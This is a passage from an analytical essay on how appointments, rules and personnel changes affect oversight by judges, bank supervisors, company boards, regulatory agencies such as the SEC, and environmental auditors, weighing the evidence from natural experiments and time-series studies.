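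Some of these judges probably feared for their jobs, but their instructions had changed too. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that new orders from the Board of Immigration Appeals had led judges to refuse bond hearings and to dismiss cases at the government's request so that officers could make an arrest. The judges were also advised to grant asylum more sparingly. Applicants' nationality and whether they have a lawyer also affect denial rates. A judge whose denial rate rose from 50% to 83% might have feared for her job, followed a binding precedent or heard a different set of claims, and we can't tell which from TRAC's totals.

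It is also unclear what the new judges would have done if left alone. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Immigration Judges Pushed to Deny Asylum* (2026) cites people familiar with an October 2025 training, who said that appeals-board judges and others told three dozen trainees to grant asylum only in rare circumstances. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project relays an Associated Press report that military lawyers serving as temporary judges had ordered removal in 78% of cases, compared with 63% for all other judges. One of them, Christopher Day, lost the post after five weeks, and people suspected that he had granted asylum too often. The 15-point gap may not be the effect of choosing different people. The raw gap between Trump's and Obama's appointees also looked convincing until Hausman and colleagues compared judges in the same court and month.

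### Bank supervisors who take turns

A fixed timetable can be as useful as a lottery for comparing overseers. Many US banks have a state charter and answer to both a state and a federal supervisor, who take turns examining them on a schedule set in advance. Neither the bank nor the supervisors can bring forward the stricter examiner's visit when the bank is in trouble. Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014) used this rotation in *Inconsistent Regulators*. The comparison is particularly good because the overseer changes while the bank keeps the same managers and mostly the same loans.

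Federal supervisors downgraded banks' safety ratings almost twice as often as state supervisors did, even though both used the same rating system. State supervisors also gave more upgrades, which reversed some of the federal downgrades. A strict examiner's effect on a bank may therefore last only until a lenient one's next visit.

Agarwal and colleagues also found that banks failed more often in states where the two supervisors' ratings differed more. Bank failures matter more than ratings, but the rotation timetable provides less support for this finding. The rotation does not determine which state a bank is in, and states with lenient supervisors may differ from others in many ways, such as having a housing boom or weaker banks.

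### Directors who die suddenly or arrive by law

Company directors are not assigned at random, as judges are by the wheel. Existing directors and chief executives choose new members, and on Hermalin and Weisbach's account they choose more independent ones after bad results, which makes the new members' effect hard to isolate. *The Impact of Governance Reform on Board Functioning and Firm Value* (Kang, Kim and Low, 2014) illustrates this problem. It covers independent directors who had never sat on a company board before, at about 2,600 US firms from 1998 to 2010. After the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 tightened corporate governance rules, companies with such newcomers were more likely to dismiss a chief executive for poor results, and paid their chief executives less, particularly if the newcomer sat on the pay committee.

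If inexperienced directors deferred to management, one would expect the opposite. But the companies chose these directors, and a board that had already decided to be tougher might look outside the usual circle. Its toughness would then explain both the appointment and the pay.

*The value of independent directors* (Nguyen and Nielsen, 2010) studied unplanned departures. When an independent director died suddenly, the company's share price fell by 0.85% on average. For a company worth $2 billion, that is $17 million, a large loss for one seat among eight or ten. The fall depended on how independent the director had been and on who else was on the board.

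The timing of a director's fatal heart attack has almost nothing to do with the company's prospects. But the change in share price reflects what investors believed the director was worth, and they can't see most of what happens in a boardroom. It also reflects the difficulty of finding a successor. Nguyen and Nielsen tried to separate the value of independence from the value of the person's skills, but neither estimate shows which decisions would have gone differently.

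Laws that force companies to add outsiders provide another comparison. Around the time of Sarbanes-Oxley, new US rules required some boards to bring in more outside directors, while others already had enough. Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas (2010), in *When are outside directors effective?*, compared changes in the performance of the two groups. On average the outsiders made no significant difference, but this average concealed opposite effects. Performance improved at companies about which outsiders could easily get information, and it got worse at companies where information was costly. (They judged this partly by how many financial analysts followed a company and how well those analysts predicted its earnings.)

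An outside director of a retailer can check what managers tell her, because anyone can study its sales and competitors, but at a firm that develops an unfamiliar technology, she may have to rely on the people she is supposed to supervise. If she then insists on decisions she doesn't understand, the company could do worse than it would have with an insider in her place.

### Workers on the board

Some countries reserve board seats for employees' representatives, who are usually a minority. Germany used to require all stock corporations to give workers a third of the seats on the supervisory board, which appoints and monitors the managers. A law of August 1994 ended the requirement for small stock corporations that incorporated afterwards, but older ones still had to comply. Two companies founded a few months apart could therefore have different boards for decades.

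Jäger, Schoefer and Heining (2021) compared such companies in *Labor in the Boardroom*. Because a company's age alone might matter, they also compared firms founded before and after the date among those with a legal form the change didn't affect. Companies with worker directors invested more in buildings and equipment, although many economists had expected these directors to push for higher wages and so discourage owners from investing. The companies also outsourced less. Wages did not rise relative to what similar workers earned elsewhere, and there was no clear effect on profits.

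So worker directors seem to have changed what companies did, even though shareholders' representatives could always outvote them, but not in the way either supporters or critics had expected. Perhaps they agreed to wage restraint in return for investment that would keep jobs at the plant. Regular meetings may also have made each side more willing to believe the other. The comparison can't show which of these happened, or whether any vote went differently.

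*Do Employees Benefit from Worker Representation on Corporate Boards?* (Blandhol, Mogstad and colleagues, 2020) found that worker directors in Norway had little or no effect on workers' earnings after accounting for company size and union membership. Workers at companies with worker directors did earn more, and their earnings were less exposed to the company's bad years. But these companies were also larger and more unionised, and such companies tend to treat workers better with or without worker directors.

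The two studies had similar findings on wages, where the worker directors had the most obvious interest. These findings don't show that worker directors do nothing at all, because most of the changes in Germany were in investment, and the Norwegian study concentrated on pay and job security.

### Women on the board

In 2003 Norway passed a law that came to require women to hold about 40% of the board seats at its public companies. Few companies were close to that, so most needed several new directors within a few years. In *The Changing of the Boards*, Ahern and Dittmar (2012) used the number of women already on each board to measure how much the law forced the company to change. Companies that had to change more lost more market value when the government announced the plan, and their value relative to their assets declined in the following years. The new boards were younger and had less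 experience of running companies, which Ahern and Dittmar thought made them worse advisers.

Eckbo, Nygaard and Thorburn (2022) reexamined the evidence in *Valuation Effects of Norway's Board Gender-Quota Law Revisited* and found no statistically significant effect on value. Much of the dispute is about how many independent pieces of evidence a single announcement provides. Suppose that on the day of the announcement, shares in 60 companies without women directors fall 3%, while shares in 40 companies with some women directors don't move. If most of the 60 are shipping firms and freight rates fell that morning, their shares moved together for a reason unrelated to the quota, and the number of independent observations is much closer to one than to a hundred. Standard tests that ignore this will greatly overstate the certainty of the result.

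The quota is therefore weak evidence that forced appointments harm companies, and no evidence that they help. It is also hard to say what it shows about women as newcomers, because the law changed the mix of ages and experience on boards as well as the share of women.

American boards took in new women more gradually and mostly without a law requiring it. In *Continuity and Change on Corporate Boards*, Cziraki and Robertson (2026) followed US public companies from 1990 to 2022. When one woman and no men joined a board, it grew by 0.36 seats on average, so roughly a third of boards added a seat for her and the rest gave her the seat of a departing director. Between 2010 and 2022, more than half of this growth disappeared within a year, and boards were back to their earlier size after three years. When a man joined instead, the board grew by 0.94 seats in the same period, and some of that growth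 lasted.

The men who left had not served shorter terms than usual. Boards seem to have appointed a woman when they found one, waited for a man to retire and then left his seat empty. The order matters in the voting models because adding a tenth director to a board of nine dilutes everyone's vote a little, whereas replacing a director removes a vote that the old majority may have relied on. For the first year or two, a newcomer in an extra seat serves with all the directors who were there before her.

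Cziraki and Robertson studied how boards "absorbed" the women, using the word to describe the seats the women held. Women's share of seats on audit and nominating committees rose in step with their share of board seats. Their share of executive committee seats rose much less, and the shortfall remained, though smaller, when the researchers left out chief executives. The data don't show whether the women came to agree with their colleagues.

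One study examined a 2018 California law that required boards to include women, which courts later struck down. It compared companies that did not yet comply with those that did, then subtracted the same difference among companies in other states. At the companies that did not yet comply, the percentage of women directors with no previous board experience rose by about 12 points more in 2019 and 10.5 points more in 2021 than the comparison would predict. Boards grew by almost half a seat in 2021 and shrank back the next year. The law thus brought in people whom boards had not been choosing, but the study doesn't cover what those boards later decided.

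### Why one seat can matter on a panel and not on a board

Much of the difference comes from the number of votes a newcomer needs, which leaves a lone reformer on a large board much less likely to succeed than an equally persuasive judge on a small panel. Suppose that a newcomer favours a change, all her colleagues start out against it, and she has a 14% chance of winning over each one, about the size of the panel effect in sex discrimination cases. On a panel of three, she needs one of the other two, and her chance is 26%. On a board of nine, she needs four of the other eight, and her chance is below 2%. If three such newcomers join the board together, they need two of the remaining six. Their chance is 20%, nearly as high as the single judge's, even if having three advocates makes each colleague no easier to persuade.

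Judges on a panel also have less reason than company directors to resist a colleague's view. They will sit with other colleagues in the next case, and a man who accepts a woman's reading of one employment dispute gives up nothing he cares about in the other twelve areas of law. A director who gives way on a chief executive's pay has to live with the decision and keep working with the chief executive.

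All three judges on a panel also read the same briefs and lower-court findings, and none of the parties controls what they may see. A woman on the panel who thinks an employer's explanation is a pretext can point to evidence in the record. Directors, by contrast, depend on managers for most of what they read, which is presumably why the outside directors in Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas's study helped only where information was easy to get. An outvoted director can still tell colleagues something they don't know, but only if she has good information.

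Researchers' choice of measures also makes boards look less responsive than panels. Boyd and colleagues counted votes on the question women were likely to know more about. Studies of boards mostly measure profits or share prices, which depend on many things besides the board's decisions, so a director could change several decisions without a detectable effect on either. If the German researchers had looked only at profits, they would have found no clear effect of worker directors and missed the change in investment.

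Immigration judges fit neither pattern because each decides alone. A new judge can't be outvoted, but she has no colleagues' votes to change either, so even a very unusual judge affects only her own cases. Sessions changed the rule without having to persuade each judge, and judges appointed under several presidents began to refuse claims they would have granted the month before.

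## Regulatory agencies before and after new leaders

Like Sessions at the Justice Department, the heads of regulatory agencies can direct a whole staff at once. But they aren't chosen at random, and an agency has only one set of leaders at a time, so researchers compare the agency with its own past. They count regular outputs, such as inspections, penalties or rulings, and look for a break in the trend when new leaders arrive. Statisticians call this design an interrupted time series.

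### How to read a break in a series

Suppose a safety agency made 490 inspections in one quarter, 480 in the next, and so on down to 420 in the eighth, because it wasn't replacing inspectors who retired. A new head then takes over, and the agency makes 350, 340, 330 and 320 inspections in the next four quarters. The quarterly average has fallen from 455 to 335, a drop of 120. If the old trend had continued, the agency would have made 410, 400, 390 and 380 inspections, an average of 395, so half of the drop would have happened without the new head.

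The usual model for such a series is

Yₜ = a + bt + cDₜ + d(t − T)Dₜ + eₜ,

where Yₜ is the count in period t, T is the first period under the new leaders, Dₜ is 0 before T and 1 from then on, and eₜ is random variation. The old trend is b, the immediate jump is c and the change in trend is d. In the example, b is −10, c is −60 and d is 0. A head who works slowly, say by hiring a different kind of inspector, would affect d more than c.

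Researchers can control for changes in the budget, the number of staff or the law. This works well if these changed for reasons unrelated to the new head. If she encouraged inspectors to leave, though, controlling for the number of inspectors hides part of her effect. If a law took effect in the month she arrived, researchers can't separate its effect from hers using the agency's figures alone. They might be able to do so by comparing the agency with a similar one that came under the same law but kept its old head.

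### Evidence that agencies respond

The National Labor Relations Board decides disputes between US employers and unions. In *Control and Feedback in Economic Regulation*, Moe (1985) studied how the board balanced the interests of the two sides. Moe found that presidents, congressional committees, courts, the board's staff, employers, unions and economic conditions all significantly affected its decisions. Moe also found that the board, its staff and the two sides kept adjusting to one another.

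These adjustments can make a lasting change look temporary. If unions bring 100 complaints a year and the board upholds the strongest 60, their success rate is 60%. If new members then uphold only the strongest 40, the rate falls to 40%. The unions then stop bringing the 30 weakest complaints. The board still upholds 40, but out of 70, so the rate rises to 57%. Workers still lose 20 complaints a year that the old board would have upheld, but a researcher who followed only the success rate might think the old staff had won over the new members within a year or two.

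*The American System of Shared Powers* (Snyder and Weingast, 2000) models how politicians use appointments to steer the same board. The president and the Senate first bargain over a target policy, then choose members to bring it about. On this account, the new members carry out a change that elected politicians have already agreed on. A break in the series when they arrive would be real, but it would not be due to their personal qualities, since other people with the same views would have produced it too.

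*The Dynamics of Political Control of the Bureaucracy* (Wood and Waterman, 1991) provides the broadest evidence for change. It examined the output of seven US agencies in the late Carter and early Reagan years, and all seven responded to political pressure. Appointments had the most influence, ahead of budgets, legislation, signals from Congress such as hearings, and reorganisations.

The seven agencies aren't seven independent tests, because the same election changed the leadership of the whole executive branch. The method may also favour appointments, because a new head takes office on a particular day, while a budget cut takes effect gradually as posts fall vacant and is harder to detect as a break. Still, a response in every agency is hard to reconcile with the idea that staff simply carry on as before. The counts also show more than a voting record could, because they reflect the work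 of the whole agency.

### Clean air enforcement under Reagan

B. Dan Wood's earlier study, *Principals, Bureaucrats, and Responsiveness in Clean Air Enforcements* (1988), followed the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) after Ronald Reagan became president in 1981 with a promise to lighten regulation. According to Wikisum's *Wood*, a set of student notes on the article, Wood used monthly data from 1977 to 1985. Enforcement fell for a while, but then moved against the president's wishes. Wood concluded that elected politicians have limited influence over an agency that has ample resources and staff who are keen to use them.

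The conclusion depends heavily on which years are counted. Someone who stopped counting soon after the fall would have reported that Reagan controlled the agency, while someone who compared only the first and last years might have missed the fall.

The recovery may have another cause. Reagan's first administrator, Anne Gorsuch Burford, resigned in March 1983 after a long fight with Congress, and William Ruckelshaus, who had founded the agency's enforcement programme in the 1970s, replaced her. Any increase after that date could be due to him as well as the staff. Congress had also made its displeasure clear, and the Clean Air Act was still in force, so officials who issued the penalties it called for were not necessarily defying anyone.

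According to *Testing the Theoretical Determinants of Political Control*, Wood and Waterman considered the basic question settled and wanted research on what helps or limits political control. The paper found little progress since then, probably because such research needs data on many things at once, including an agency's expertise, its outside support and its freedom over its budget. Most of what scholars know about resistance inside agencies comes from talking to the people who work there.

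### Why leaders depend on career staff

The political scientist Hugh Heclo interviewed senior officials in Washington for *A Government of Strangers* (1977). He found that political appointees often spent much of their time learning the job and left after about two years. They were strangers to one another as well as to the agency. Career officials knew which office had to approve a document, why the last attempt at a reform had failed and who in Congress would object to a new one. They could defeat an appointee without disobeying her, just by not volunteering what they knew.

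On this view, career staff slow institutional change even if they have no wish to obstruct it. A new head who asks for a tougher inspection policy gets a draft that follows the old one, because that is what her staff know how to write. She may be about to leave by the time she can tell that the new policy is much like the old one.

For *What Motivates Bureaucrats?* (2000), Marissa Martino Golden interviewed career officials in four federal agencies about the Reagan years, when many of them disliked what their new leaders wanted. Most had cooperated, though some argued with their bosses first. Lawyers in the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division resisted more than most, but outright sabotage was rare. The officials may have remembered themselves as more loyal than they were, since loyalty is part of their professional code.

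Both accounts can be right. Golden's officials were mostly willing to carry out instructions, but Heclo's appointees often didn't know what instructions to give. Even an official who answers every question can't help a new boss much if the boss doesn't know what to ask.

What new leaders want also matters. An agency head can reduce penalties by refusing to approve them, which takes no expertise, but bringing a new kind of case requires finding investigators who can build it. Staff inertia should therefore slow leaders who want an agency to do more, or to do something unfamiliar, much more than leaders who want it to do less.

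Feinstein and Wood (2023; a different Wood) studied rulemaking in "divided" agencies, where political appointees and career staff are far apart politically. These agencies took longer over rules, were more willing to consider late comments, and issued fewer and shorter final rules. But they completed their proposed rules as often as other agencies did. If staff were using delay to block rules they disliked, we would expect more proposals to fail. Feinstein and Wood suggest that appointees use the extra time to get advice from outside experts who share their politics. That would be a sensible response to the problem Heclo described, because appointees who don't trust insiders' information could get their own. Completion rates might also be similar because appointees in divided agencies propose only the rules they expect to finish.

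A president might try to overcome inertia by adding more appointees. Lewis (2011) noted that most research assumes this increases presidential control, and named the Federal Emergency Management Agency, the US disaster agency, among the cases that cast doubt on that assumption. The agency had two to three times as many political appointees as others of its size. Trump's second administration is also reducing the number of career leaders as it adds appointees, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *The Politicization of Federal Leadership*, which warns of mismanagement and lost capacity. Cutting career leaders may reduce inertia, but it also leaves an agency with fewer people who know how to carry out new leaders' decisions.

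### Securities enforcement after January 2025

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) polices US financial markets and publishes yearly counts of its enforcement actions. Its chair Gary Gensler, a Democratic appointee, stepped down in January 2025. Mark Uyeda, a Republican who had sat on the commission since 2022, became acting chair, and Paul Atkins took over in April. The SEC's fiscal year begins in October, so fiscal 2025 covers the last months under Gensler and the first under his successors.

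The figures below come from National Law Review's *Fewer Cases, Sharper Focus* (2026) and, for 2022, from Legal 500's *SEC Enforcement 2026 Year In Review* (2026). Standalone actions are new cases. Follow-on actions bar or suspend people from the industry after a conviction or court order. The third row covers companies that failed to file required reports on time.

| Kind of action | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
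|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standalone | 462 | 501 | 431 | 303 | 235 |
| Follow-on | 169 | 162 | 93 | 69 | 47 |
| Delinquent filings | 129 | 121 | 59 | 84 | 66 |
| Total | 760 | 784 | 583 | 456 | 348 |

The 2026 total was the lowest since 1991, according to a Reuters review in The Straits Times' *US SEC enforcement activity plunges two years into Trump administration* (2026). But the decline began under Gensler. With only yearly totals, the new leaders' apparent effect depends almost entirely on the trend one assumes. If the SEC would otherwise have kept to its 2022–2024 average of 709 actions, the 2026 total was 361 below that level. Extending a straight line through those three years gives 444 actions for 2026, 96 more than the actual total. If the 26% fall between 2023 and 2024 had recurred in each of the next two years, there would have been 322 actions in 2026, fewer than the actual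 348, which would mean the new leaders kept enforcement up.

The SEC's pace of enforcement dropped abruptly around the change of leadership and then stayed roughly level. The yearly totals make this look like a gradual decline because the fiscal 2025 figure mixes the two periods. In a press release on Gensler's last working day, the SEC (2025) announced that it had filed 200 actions from October to December 2024 and more than 40 in the first 17 days of January, or about 68 a month. Subtracting these from the year's total leaves about 216 for the remaining eight and a half months, or 26 a month. In fiscal 2026 the rate was 29 a month.

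The drop from 68 to 26 actions a month exaggerates the effect, because Gensler's last months were unusually busy. The SEC (2026), in its results for fiscal 2025, described "an unprecedented rush" to bring cases before the inauguration. This was the new leadership describing its predecessor, but the old leadership had also boasted of the record. Some of the cases had also been delayed. In June 2024 the Supreme Court ruled in *SEC v. Jarkesy* that people whom the SEC accuses of fraud have a right to a jury when it seeks civil penalties. A former enforcement director, quoted in Gibson Dunn's *Securities Enforcement 2024 Year-End Update* (2025), said that the ruling had set the division back two months or more, and that October and November showed what the previous year would have looked like without the delay. The fiscal 2024 average of 49 actions a month may be a fairer starting point, and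 the fall from there to 26 is still nearly half.

Republican leaders do not always bring so few cases. The law firm Gesmer Updegrove, in *Prepare For Battle* (2026), calculated an average of about 799 actions a year in fiscal 2018 to 2020, during Trump's first term, compared with 810 in Obama's last three full years.

### Which cases disappeared

The clearest change was in crypto cases. Starting in February 2025, the SEC dropped seven that it had brought under Gensler, including those against the exchanges Coinbase and Binance. It dropped four of them while Uyeda was acting chair, before Atkins arrived. Uyeda had often dissented under Gensler, so in this case nobody inside the agency had to be persuaded. The old majority had outvoted him for more than two years, and in 2024 he would have seemed to have very little influence, but he then became part of the new majority, much as the voting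 models predict.

The new leaders also ended a campaign against firms that had failed to keep records of business messages sent through personal phones and unapproved apps. Since fiscal 2022 the campaign had produced 95 actions and $2.3 billion in penalties, which the SEC now calls "a misallocation of Commission resources". In fiscal 2024, according to National Law Review, record-keeping cases led to penalties for more than 70 firms. If each firm was a separate case, ending the campaign could account for roughly a third of the fall in standalone actions between 2024 and 2026.

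One of the sharpest drops was in actions against public companies. Cornerstone Research's *SEC Enforcement Actions Against Public Companies and Subsidiaries Drop by 30%* (2025) counted 56 actions against these companies and their subsidiaries in fiscal 2025, 52 under Gensler and four afterwards. Such actions usually decline in a year when the leadership changes, but 52 was the highest figure for an outgoing chair, and four the lowest for an incoming one, since at least 2013. The Brattle Group's *New Brattle Report Finds SEC Enforcement Activity Remains Subdued in H1 FY26* (2026) reported no cases under the law against bribing foreign officials in the first half of fiscal 2026.

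Atkins said he wanted to hold more individuals accountable, but the evidence on this is more mixed. Nearly nine in ten of the standalone actions filed under him and Uyeda in fiscal 2025 charged at least one person. The SEC (2026) reported a share of only two-thirds for fiscal 2026, the same as for fiscal 2025 as a whole. Legal 500's *SEC Announces Enforcement Results For Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) attributes about 45 of that year's 235 standalone actions to sweeps against firms that had allegedly filed false versions of the form investment advisers use to register, which may partly explain the lower share. If none of those 45 charged an individual, the share among the other 190 was about 82%, so the shift towards individuals may have lasted. Leaders who had criticised their predecessors for chasing numbers also got almost a fifth of that year's standalone actions from sweeps.

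Money is a much worse measure of enforcement activity than the number of cases. The SEC obtained orders for $17.9 billion in fiscal 2025, more than double the previous record, in a year when its activity collapsed. Most of this came from judgments in a long-running case over Robert Allen Stanford's $8 billion Ponzi scheme. Excluding those judgments and amounts that defendants had already settled through other courts, the total was $2.7 billion. In fiscal 2026 it was $1.095 billion.

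### What else changed at the SEC

The SEC also lost many of its staff. GAO's *Securities and Exchange Commission* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors, found that the enforcement division had 1,305 employees at the end of fiscal 2024 and lost 18% of them over the following year. If each remaining employee had brought as many cases as before, standalone actions would have fallen from 431 to about 353. They fell to 235, so on this rough calculation the loss of staff explains about 40% of the decline, and it could explain more if the people who left were the most productive. The auditors also interviewed 61 employees across the agency, who were not chosen to be representative, and 33 said that departing colleagues had unique knowledge or specialist expertise.

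It is hard to say how much of this loss the new leaders caused. The chairman made the final decision to pay people to leave early. But the government's personnel office offered staff a separate resignation deal, bypassing SEC management, and the agency had stopped hiring at the start of fiscal 2024 because of its funding, more than a year before Gensler left. An estimate of the new leaders' effect would include none of the loss if the model held staff numbers constant, and all of it if the model ignored them. A government shutdown in late 2025 also interrupted work.

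The speed of the change fits the idea that leaders can stop an agency's work more easily than they can redirect it. The SEC dropped the Coinbase case within six weeks of Gensler's departure. The agency estimates that the fraud cases its new leaders say they prefer often take two years or more to build. Many of the cases it filed in fiscal 2026 must therefore have begun under Gensler, and most cases from investigations that staff opened under Atkins will come later. David Woodcock, the enforcement director, argued in November 2026 that "activity and effectiveness are not the same". He may be right, but it will take a few more years of results to show whether the division has shifted its effort to fraud or just reduced it.

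The next two years may also test Wood and Waterman's conclusion that appointments influence agencies more than signals from Congress do. Democrats won control of Congress in the 2026 midterms, and Senator Elizabeth Warren, who is likely to lead the committee that oversees the SEC, has promised close scrutiny of its enforcement. Gesmer Updegrove thinks enforcement could rise again under the same Republican leaders, in which case a new chair could not be the cause.

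### What the counts leave out

The number of cases an agency brings is the number of violations multiplied by the share it detects and pursues, so none of these series measures how regulated firms behave. If 1,000 firms break a rule and the agency pursues 30% of them, it brings 300 cases. If violations then double and it pursues only 15%, it still brings 300. A fall in cases can mean that firms are behaving better, that the agency is looking less hard, or that it no longer regards the conduct as a violation.

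The SEC received 53,753 tips, complaints and referrals in fiscal 2025, a record and nearly 19% more than the year before. The increase could be due to more misconduct, people becoming quicker to complain, or a few large frauds with many victims. A better measure would have to be one that the agency's priorities don't affect, such as the bank failures that Agarwal and colleagues used, or investors' losses from frauds that come to light years later.

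Firms may also react well before or long after an agency changes course. Suppose a broker saves $1 million by ignoring a rule and would pay a $30 million penalty if caught. With a 5% chance of being caught, the expected penalty is $1.5 million, so compliance is cheaper. At 4%, compliance is still cheaper, and the broker changes nothing. At 3%, the expected penalty is $900,000, and breaking the rule becomes cheaper. A large fall in enforcement could thus leave some firms' conduct unchanged, while a small one could lead others to start breaking the rule.

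The campaign over business messages would be a good place to look. Firms that paid part of the $2.3 billion presumably bought software to archive their employees' messages and told them to stay off private apps. They may have kept these systems, since they had already paid for them and a future commission could revive the cases. Or traders may have gone back to their own phones within months. The SEC's enforcement figures would look the same either way, because it would no longer be bringing the cases.

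## Appointment, term and removal rules compared

The same person can be a strict overseer under one set of rules and a lenient one under another. An auditor hired by a factory has reasons to overlook its faults, because the factory may not hire them again, whereas a judge with life tenure doesn't face that pressure. Rules are also easier to change than people. The most important rules here determine who chooses and pays overseers, how long they serve, what they can hope for afterwards and who can dismiss them. Researchers know a good deal about how payment affects oversight, but surprisingly little about the effects of dismissal rules.

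### Directors who owe their seats to the chief executive

Chief executives rarely appoint directors outright, but they can steer the choice. Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2014), in *Co-opted Boards*, used a simple count as a measure of this influence. A co-opted director is one who joined the board after the sitting chief executive took office, and

co-opted share = directors who joined after the chief executive took office ÷ all directors.

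In a sample of small, medium-sized and large US companies from 1996 to 2010, the average share of directors who arrived after the chief executive was 47%, on boards of about ten, according to a summary by the CFA Institute (2015).

Boards with a larger share of co-opted directors monitor less. A chief executive's results have less influence on whether he keeps his job, his pay goes up without depending more on results, and the company invests more. As a made-up example, boards with few co-opted directors might dismiss 4% of chief executives after a good year and 12% after a bad one, while boards with many might dismiss 4% and 6%.

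Coles and colleagues also counted only the independent directors who had joined before the chief executive. This count explained the quality of monitoring better than the usual measure of independence. Suppose eight of a board's ten directors have no business or family ties to the company, but six of those eight joined after the chief executive. The company can truthfully call its board 80% independent, but the stricter count gives 20%. Laws that force a board to add outside directors raise the usual figure but not the stricter one, because everyone who joins under the sitting chief executive counts as co-opted. This definition may be too broad, since it includes a director whom angry shareholders push onto the board even if the chief executive fought to keep her out.

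The share also rises automatically the longer a chief executive stays. If one of the ten original directors is replaced each year, it reaches 0.6 after six years and drops back to zero when a new chief executive takes over. A high share may therefore indicate a chief executive who was good enough to last, and whom companies would pay more and dismiss less often anyway. In Hermalin and Weisbach's bargaining model, success also allows him to get friendlier directors. Huang, Lim and Ng (2019), in *Not Clawing the Hand that Feeds You*, point out that Coles and colleagues found effects beyond those of the chief executive's time in office and the board's independence. Time in office alone therefore doesn't explain the effects, but the chief executive's ability still might, and it is much harder to measure.

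Huang and colleagues studied boards' decisions on whether to adopt a clawback, a rule that lets a company take back executives' pay if it later has to correct its accounts. They used 2,900 yearly observations of companies that adopted one between 2007 and 2013. The higher the share of co-opted directors, the less likely a board was to adopt a clawback in a given year. The relationship was stronger if a co-opted director sat on the pay committee. It was also stronger if the company had corrected its accounts before, which made it more likely that executives would have to return pay. That last result is hard to explain by saying that co-opted boards didn't need a clawback.

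However, Huang and colleagues cite research finding that, of 242 companies that had to correct their accounts after adopting a clawback, only three recovered any pay. A director who votes for a clawback may therefore change the board's policy without affecting what executives keep.

Miah and Hasan (2025) found in *How Co-Opted Boards Lead to Anti-Takeover Provisions* that co-opted boards also adopt more takeover defences. This would weaken another check on managers, since an outside buyer can replace them when the board won't.

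*The bright side of co-opted boards* defends these directors by linking them to more innovation, mainly where they are independent. It also confirms that co-opted boards tie pay and dismissal less closely to results. The two sides therefore largely agree about what such boards do, but disagree about whether it's bad. A research project may lose money for five years before it succeeds, and a chief executive who expects to lose his job after two bad years won't start it. Protecting him from dismissal removes that obstacle, but it also protects a chief executive who spends five years on a project that was never going to work. It might also help a director who wants the company to do something costly and prudent, such as delaying a product to fix a fault, because the chief executive would have less to fear from a poor quarter.

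### Auditors who don't depend on the firms they audit

Regulators in the Indian state of Gujarat let researchers test the random assignment of environmental auditors, which nobody allows for company directors. Many industrial plants there had to submit yearly pollution audits, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 plants. For about half of them, chosen at random, the regulator assigned the auditor by lot and paid a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technicians repeated some of the measurements as a check, and in the second year auditors also earned more for accurate reports.

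At the remaining plants, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although true emissions were typically higher. They reported that about 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but 59% did. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied.

Auditors used to have a strong incentive to lie. If an auditor had 30 clients who each paid the same fee, 15 of them over the limit, and ten of those 15 would go elsewhere after an honest report, he would lose a third of his income by being honest. When the regulator assigns the work, he loses no income by reporting honestly, and he might lose the work if a second measurement exposes a false report.

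Duflo and colleagues also found that plants whose auditors worked under the new rules cut their emissions by about 0.2 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much plants typically differ from one another), with most of the reduction coming from the dirtiest plants. So changing who chose and paid the overseers changed how the firms they oversaw behaved. Few studies of overseers measure such effects, and most of those that do can't rule out that the firms would have changed anyway. This study can, because a lottery decided which plants came under the new rules.

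The experiment changed several things at once, so the effect of each is unknown. Central payment might have achieved little without the repeat measurements, or vice versa. Plants also had a reason to respond to honest reports because the regulator could penalise or close them. Two years is a short time for plants and auditors to find a new way to collude. Finally, a second technician can check a particulate reading within days, which isn't possible for a director's judgement that a merger is too risky.

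### Board tenure

An overseer who stays longer learns more about the institution but also makes friends there. *Zombie Board* (Huang and Hilary, 2018) studied this trade-off at 2,222 US companies from 1998 to 2010, measuring tenure as the average number of years a board's outside directors had served. Company value relative to assets rose with average tenure up to about ten years and then fell. The quality of acquisitions, financial reporting and executive pay decisions followed the same pattern.

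Huang and Hilary fitted a parabola, which in simplified form is

V = a + bT − cT²,

where V is the company's value, T is average tenure in years and a stands for everything else. The bT term represents what directors gain by learning and cT² what they lose by growing too comfortable. Value peaks where T = b/2c. According to their estimates, raising average tenure from 5 to 7 years goes with an increase in value of 2.7% of a standard deviation, and lowering it from 13 to 11 years goes with an increase of 1.3%. Putting both figures into the equation gives b = 3.35 and c = 0.167, with a peak at 10 years.

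These effects are small, but the shape of the curve matters for term limits. On a board whose eight outside directors have each served 16 years, replacing three with newcomers lowers average tenure to 10 years and raises predicted value by 5.9% of a standard deviation. Replacing all eight at once lowers average tenure to zero and reduces predicted value by 10.9% of a standard deviation. If the curve describes cause and effect, a strict limit that empties a board in a single year might therefore be worse than no limit.

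Long average tenure may be a result of poor performance rather than its cause, because companies that are doing badly can have trouble recruiting and so keep their existing directors. The fitted curve is also a parabola, which has to be symmetrical. If value rose for six years, stayed level until year 14 and then fell, the same equation would still produce a peak at about year ten.

Sudden deaths of directors provide a better test because they change average tenure without anyone deciding to. If eight outside directors have served ten years on average and a ninth has served 28, the average is 12. The ninth director's death lowers it to 10, which should help the company according to the curve. Huang and Hilary found that share prices, adjusted for market movements, rose 1% over three days when a sudden death brought a board closer to the estimated best tenure and fell 1.4% when it took a board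 further away. The average fall that Nguyen and Nielsen found after such deaths may combine similar rises and falls.

Investors' opinions of the individual directors could also explain this result. When a death lowers a board's high average tenure, the director who died was usually old and had served for decades. Investors may have expected little more from such directors, however long their colleagues had served. The deaths make it more credible that long service has drawbacks, but they don't confirm that ten years is the turning point.

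*Do Directors Have a Use-By Date?* puts the turning point at eight to nine years, using data on up to 3,800 US companies between 1996 and 2016. The decline after that was steeper at fast-growing companies, where what a director learned ten years ago is less likely to apply. But shares in companies whose boards had an average tenure of more than 12 years did better than shares in those averaging less than two, by about 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points a month.

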